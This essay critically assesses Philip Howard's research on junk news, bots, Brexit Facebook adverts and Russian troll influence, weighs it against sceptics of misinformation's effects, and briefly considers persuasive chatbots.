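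Much of the press missed the distinction between junk news and fake news. The Guardian headlined its story "Fake news sharing in US is a rightwing thing, says study" (Hern 2018). The journalism site Nieman Lab objected that junk news was a much wider category than fake news. It called several entries on the list "real headscratchers": National Review, a long-established conservative magazine; Mediaite, which covers the news media; the New York Daily News; Rasmussen Reports; and the conservative group Judicial Watch. *Washington Post* columnist Erik Wemple thought the team's plan sensible but wrote that the study might, at least in part, have "merely caught conservatives sharing conservative journalism".

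The American Conservative's *Oxford's Junk Science on Fake News* quoted that remark without "at least in part" and called it exactly right. The magazine counted 78 right-leaning sites, 10 apolitical ones and only three on the left: Mediaite, Occupy Democrats and Shareblue. It found it implausible that sites such as Daily Kos, Salon and Alternet had not been classified as junk news.

The count of three is too low. The published list also includes Bipartisan Report, Crooks and Liars, and the New York Daily News, which makes at least six. The list has only 90 distinct outlets, because the conservative site WND appears twice, once under its mobile address. But six out of 90 is a small share, so the correction hardly weakens the magazine's point.

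Howard's explanations did not support the classifications. He told Wemple that he thought National Review had "lost points on commentary masking as news". This matches part of the bias test and perhaps the counterfeit test, but a source had to fail three of the five tests. He said that Mediaite was probably on the list because the far right linked to its stories as if they were news items, but none of the tests covers who shares a source. He told the news agency McClatchy that anybody "in their right mind" would call these sites extremist, sensationalist or conspiratorial, and that they used swear words or capitals in headlines. Those are signs of failing the style test, but they hardly describe National Review or a polling company.

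The disputed entries make little difference to one of the main results, that the Trump Support group shared 87 of the 91 sources. If the five outlets that puzzled Nieman Lab came off the list, along with Pastebin and the Drudge Report, the group would still have shared at least 80 of the remaining 84, or 95 percent. The effect on the group's 55 percent share of junk links could be larger, but it cannot be calculated because the memo does not give the number of links to each site.

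### Did the sample tilt the list?

A more serious objection is that the team drew its list from tweets posted in November 2016, when, according to Howard and colleagues, people used Trump hashtags more than twice as often as Clinton hashtags. A poor site popular with Trump's supporters was therefore more likely to reach the coders than an equally poor site popular with Clinton's, and even fair coders could not label sites they never saw. If the team then used the list to measure who shared junk news, the left would appear to share less of it than it did.

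The team's later work partly tests this objection. Liotsiou and colleagues built a new list from 2.5 million tweets about the 2018 midterm elections, using hashtags chosen to cover both left and right. Three coders labelled each source. The 50 most shared junk sites with Facebook pages were again mostly right-leaning, with a few left-leaning ones such as Raw Story, Shareblue and Palmer Report. This weakens the objection, though a balanced set of hashtags doesn't guarantee similar numbers of tweets from each side, and the same project applied the same criteria.

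Evidence from outside the project is more convincing. MIT News reports an estimate from Brian Guay's research that Republicans share 200 to 500 percent more fake news than Democrats. That research counted fabrications from sites posing as news outlets, so it does not depend on how anyone classifies National Review. Guay attributed the gap mainly to the far larger supply of fake news on the right. If so, even an unbiased list of junk news sources would include more from the right.

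The American Conservative itself cited a study by Dartmouth political scientists as more rigorous, and that study also found that Trump supporters consumed more fake news, with a small minority accounting for most of it. To address bias among raters, Mosleh and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, used ratings of news sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and from Republicans alone. They still found that conservative users shared more links to low-quality sites. Howard's team was therefore probably right about the direction of the difference, but its figures of 55 and 58 percent are much less certain because they depend on its own list.

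### How the team revised its method

Five days after the memo appeared, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Coverage* (2018) linked to several of the critical articles and welcomed "constructive debate and criticism", but did not answer the objections. The journal article did explain how coders applied each test and why Fox News and the Huffington Post passed. Liotsiou and colleagues also published the tests that each site had failed, which let outsiders challenge individual decisions. The spreadsheet released with the February memo had contained unexplained codes, as Schenk complained.

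Bradshaw and colleagues also changed their term for accounts that posted more than 50 times a day to "amplifier accounts". The new term expressly included very active humans, although the researchers maintained that they had found very few people above the threshold.

*COMPROP Weekly Briefings*, a 2020 methodology FAQ by Au, Bright and Howard, kept the three-of-five rule with nearly the same tests. From June that year, the briefings tracked only the 15 junk sites with the most engagement. By November, the team's full list had 142 junk sites, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *ComProp Misinformation Weekly Briefing* (2020).

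The same approach could also produce reassuring results. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2020) found that junk news sites received 1.7 percent of the links shared on Twitter, a tenth of the project's figure for the 2017 British election. Professional news received 57 percent. The American Conservative had said that the criteria were flexible enough to produce any desired result, but a team set on finding a crisis would not have published these figures. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was 0.77, which the researchers called high, though it is slightly below the usual standard.

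The same memo is relevant to the project's earlier bot counts. Marchal and colleagues found 176 accounts that tweeted more than 50 times a day. They ran accounts from this group through Botometer, and only three scored above 50 percent. The researchers acknowledged that the accounts might simply belong to motivated voters.

The team does not appear to have announced the removal of any disputed outlet. *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption on Social Media* (Marchal, Neudert and colleagues, 2018) lists the top 30 junk sources for the midterms, and the aggregator paper lists the top 50. Neither list includes National Review, Mediaite or the New York Daily News. These outlets may just have been shared too little in those samples. But it seems unlikely that fewer people linked to National Review than to theoldschoolpatriot.com, which made both lists, so the coders had probably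 stopped classing the magazine as junk. The journalism institute Poynter was more open about a similar problem. In May 2019, it withdrew its own index of unreliable news sites, citing "weaknesses in the methodology", according to the Social Science Research Council's *Update*.

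## Whether the effects of misinformation are overstated

Howard's counts of bots and junk links describe what people posted. He has also made claims about how online campaigns affected voters, and his most precise claim was about Facebook adverts in the Brexit referendum.

### Did Facebook adverts decide the Brexit vote?

In late 2018, Howard wrote an expert report for four British citizens living abroad who wanted the High Court to declare the EU referendum unlawful. The Electoral Commission had found that Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, exceeded its £7 million spending limit by about £450,000. The claimants publicised Howard's conclusions in a press release, ResponseSource's *Illegal Vote Leave advertising overspend on Facebook altered EU referendum result*. He thought it "very likely" that the excess spending had changed the result. He estimated that it had converted more than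 800,000 voters in the last days of the campaign. A swing of 634,751 would have been enough for Remain to win. The Independent put the story on its front page.

The journalist James Ball, in *We Remainers need to stop trying to convince ourselves*, set out the calculation behind the estimate:

80 million people who saw the adverts × 10% who clicked × 10% of those who changed their vote = 800,000.

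Britain had only about 46.5 million voters. Anthony Masters, in *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?*, thought that Howard had added up the users reached each day, which counts the same people more than once. Ball showed that using the correct number of voters is enough to refute the argument, because one percent of 46.5 million is 465,000, well short of the swing that Remain needed. Ball also put the share of voters on Facebook at 55 percent, which would reduce the figure to about 256,000.

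Howard also assumed that everyone the adverts persuaded had switched from Remain to Leave. A switch changes the margin by two votes, but getting a Leave supporter to vote changes it by only one. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so if all 800,000 would otherwise have stayed at home, Leave would have won without them. Ball added that Howard had ignored Remain's own advertising and had done little to separate the effects of the illegal and legal spending.

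In *Susan Wilson and Others v The Prime Minister and Others*, the judge, Ouseley (2018), refused to admit Howard's report because the claimants had submitted it too late for the government to respond. He also saw no arguable weight in it. He called the treatment of 80 million Facebook users as individual voters "palpable nonsense" and criticised Howard for piling "speculation upon speculation". Ouseley rejected the case mainly because the claimants had waited too long to sue, and the Court of Appeal dismissed it in February 2019, according to *R (Wilson & Ors) v Prime Minister* (2019), a notice from 11KBW, the chambers of one of the government's barristers. A judge can't settle a question of social science, but counting all 80 million users as voters is enough reason to reject Howard's estimate. The adverts may still have had some smaller effect.

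### What Howard claimed about Russia's trolls

Howard had much better data for his 2018 report to the US Senate on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. The Senate's intelligence committee gave data from Facebook, Twitter and Google to his team and the analysis firm Graphika. The platforms had already identified the accounts, so the findings did not depend on counting posts per day to spot bots.

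Howard, Ganesh and colleagues analysed 67,502 Facebook posts, 116,205 Instagram posts and about 8.5 million tweets in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*. This is good evidence of how much the Internet Research Agency posted and what it was trying to do. Some posts, for example, urged African Americans to boycott the 2016 election.

The report is less reliable on exposure. The researchers wrote in the summary that "over 30 million users" had shared the agency's Facebook and Instagram posts. They counted just under 31 million shares on Facebook in the body, and acknowledged that the data could not show how many different users were involved. Someone who shared 50 posts would count 50 times. Fifty-four percent of the shares came in 2017, after the election.

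The researchers had almost no evidence about the effects of misinformation, because counts of likes and shares do not measure what people believed or how they voted. They wrote in their conclusion that it is difficult to understand precisely how social media affect public life, but two sentences later they called it "quite clear" that the techniques of government propagandists "have an impact".

Howard had made a similar leap in Dean Jackson's 2017 interview, *Philip Howard on Computational Propaganda's Challenge to Democracy*. He said that many American voters still believed Hillary Clinton was involved in a paedophile ring at a pizza parlour, and that this showed such opinions were "largely the result of coordinated misinformation campaigns". But the existence of a belief does not show where it came from. People who already hated Clinton may have accepted the story because it suited them.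 In the same interview Howard conceded that researchers "just kind of hope or assume" that findings from Twitter also apply to Facebook.

Howard returned to the subject in his 2020 book, *Lie Machines*, which includes a chapter titled "Tracing Impact and Influence". The publisher promised stories of the world's most "damagingly successful" misinformation campaigns, including those used in Brexit and American elections. Howard defines a lie machine as a system of people and technologies that spreads false messages for a political purpose, so a system can meet the definition without persuading anyone. In a review reposted on the project's own website (Oxford Internet Institute, *Lie Machines review in the Washington Post*, 2020), the reviewer wrote that the best analysis suggested Russian trolls had not changed the result in 2016.

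### The sceptics' argument

Sceptics such as the cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think much of the research and reporting on misinformation is alarmist. They criticise the field in general and do not single out Howard. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people are vigilant rather than gullible. He says they compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether to trust its source.

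Part of the argument is that people see little misinformation. Allen and colleagues, in a 2020 paper in *Science Advances*, found that fabricated news made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. Cordonier and Brest found that unreliable sources accounted for 0.16 percent of the time their French participants spent online, and that 61 percent of participants visited none in 30 days.

These figures and the junk news shares that Howard's team reported can both be right, because they measure different things. Howard's team measured links to a broad category of sites as a share of all links in a sample of political tweets, while Allen and colleagues measured a narrow category as a share of everything people read and watched, including entertainment. Howard's figures therefore can't show how much of an ordinary voter's attention went to junk news.

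The narrow definition is also the main weakness of the 0.15 percent figure. The misinformation researcher Jon Roozenbeek told the Pulitzer Center that if misinformation means only fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much". A survey of 150 experts by Altay and colleagues found that they often disagreed about what counts. A wider definition would include misleading claims by politicians, which may matter more than anything trolls post. *Partisanship, Propaganda and Post-Truth Politics* (2019), a study of Brexit tweets, found that two misleading claims by politicians appeared in about 32,700 tweets, compared with 7,103 tweets related to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and 3,200 from Russian troll accounts. Counting such claims makes misinformation a bigger problem than the sceptics' figure suggests, with foreign trolls a smaller part of it.

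Sceptics also argue that people may share a story they do not believe, whether as a joke, to express anger or to show which side they are on. Survey figures for belief, including belief in the pizza parlour story, also call for caution because many respondents guess. Luskin and colleagues found that the share of people giving a false answer fell from 25 to 16 percent when the question offered "don't know" and did not encourage guessing. Only 5 percent were confident in the false answer. When Allcott and Gentzkow asked Americans about popular fake headlines from the 2016 campaign, 15 percent said they had seen them, but 14 percent also said they remembered headlines that the researchers had made up.

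Even a sincere belief may not affect what people do. Kim and Kim used surveys from before and after the spread of the rumour that Barack Obama was a Muslim. More people believed the rumour afterwards, but almost all of the increase was among people already inclined to dislike Obama, and the researchers found no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him.

This part of the argument works better for elections than for violence. An election depends on what millions of people do, so a rumour that mostly reaches committed opponents will do little to change the result. But a single believer can do serious harm, even if the rumour has little effect on most people. In December 2016 a man who believed the pizza parlour story walked into the restaurant with a rifle and fired it.

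### Testing the effect of Russian tweets

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of the claim that Russia's trolls changed votes. It does not cite Howard's Senate report, but it uses data the report lacked on what individuals could have seen and how their opinions changed.

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed over eight months, 1.2 billion in all, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the agency's posts. They compared these with posts from politicians and national news media:

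| Source of posts | Average posts a day in a respondent's timeline, last month of campaign | Share of exposures that went to the most exposed 1% of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Russian agency | 4 | 70% |
| US politicians | 35 | 37% |
| National news media | 106 | 24% |

People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts therefore went to people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

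Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed their minds more. They looked at respondents' views on eight policy issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and their votes. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

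To estimate the effect on votes, their model compared people's actual exposure with no exposure. The best estimate was that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. They compared this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly described as his narrowest. He won Michigan by 0.23 points and Pennsylvania by 0.72. At first sight, an effect large enough to have decided the election is therefore possible.

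The interval probably doesn't include an effect large enough to have decided the election, because it applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21 percent of American adults. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and 0.78 percent of them switched from Clinton to Trump, the switchers would be 0.16 percent of all voters and would change the margin by about 0.33 points. That would be enough to decide Michigan, but Trump would still have won the presidency without it. This assumes that the effect was the same in every state, which is not known.

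The study has other limits. The most exposed 1 percent were only about 15 people, so the results depend heavily on a few respondents. The researchers could see which posts were in a timeline but not which people read. Exposure was not random, although comparing each person's views before and after controls for traits that stayed the same. The study covered only tweets, so it cannot rule out effects from Facebook, Instagram or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

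Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they see. Eady and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 such experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. It estimated that political adverts changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This estimate is close to the 1 percent that Howard had assumed for Vote Leave's adverts, so Ball was too harsh in calling Howard's rate "orders of magnitude" too high. But people in such experiments watch the adverts, whereas Howard applied his rate to everyone whose Facebook feed had contained one.

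### Replies to the sceptics

Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues replied to the sceptics in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that misinformation threatens democracy more than many people think. Even an effect too small for a survey of 1,500 people to detect could decide a very close election. A lie can also do harm by increasing distrust, even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, researchers and journalists who exaggerated the trolls' influence helped the campaign. Howard's Senate report could have contributed to these doubts, though nobody appears to have measured whether it did.

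Samuel Woolley, one of Howard's closest collaborators, acknowledged in *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), a review of the research, that social science showing large offline effects of bots "remains slim". He added that few researchers had connected bots directly to election results. Four years earlier, he and Howard had published their count of bots in the American election.

Howard does not appear to have answered the sceptics directly. He later co-founded the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of scientists that assesses research on threats to the quality of public information. Such a panel could help settle the dispute if it judged evidence of misinformation's effects separately from evidence of its volume.

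The argument has also become more heated. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary in a Harvard journal, describes a field facing attacks on academic freedom and a polarised debate about how serious misinformation is. It calls for research that pays more attention to context.

### Does AI change the argument?

In the 2017 interview, Howard predicted that bots would become a significant problem once they could pass for human in conversation. Chatbots can now do this, which has reopened the question of how easily people change their minds.

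Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. One of their reasons was that false stories were already plentiful and reader demand limited their reach, so making them easier to produce would make little difference. This is a good argument about posts and articles, but it applies less well to conversation, where a chatbot can answer each person's objections.

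Researchers have found that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that people resist mass persuasion, because software can hold millions of conversations at once.

The finding fits Mercier's theory better than it may seem to. He accepts that people sometimes change their minds, and a vigilant person should respond to a good argument. But vigilance protects less well against an argument that sounds good but rests on false claims, particularly if the listener can't easily check them.

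The persuasiveness of chatbots does not support Howard's earlier claims about influence, which rested on counts of posts and adverts, not on conversations. A propagandist using chatbots would have to get voters to start a conversation and stay in it, which is much harder than putting a post in their feed.
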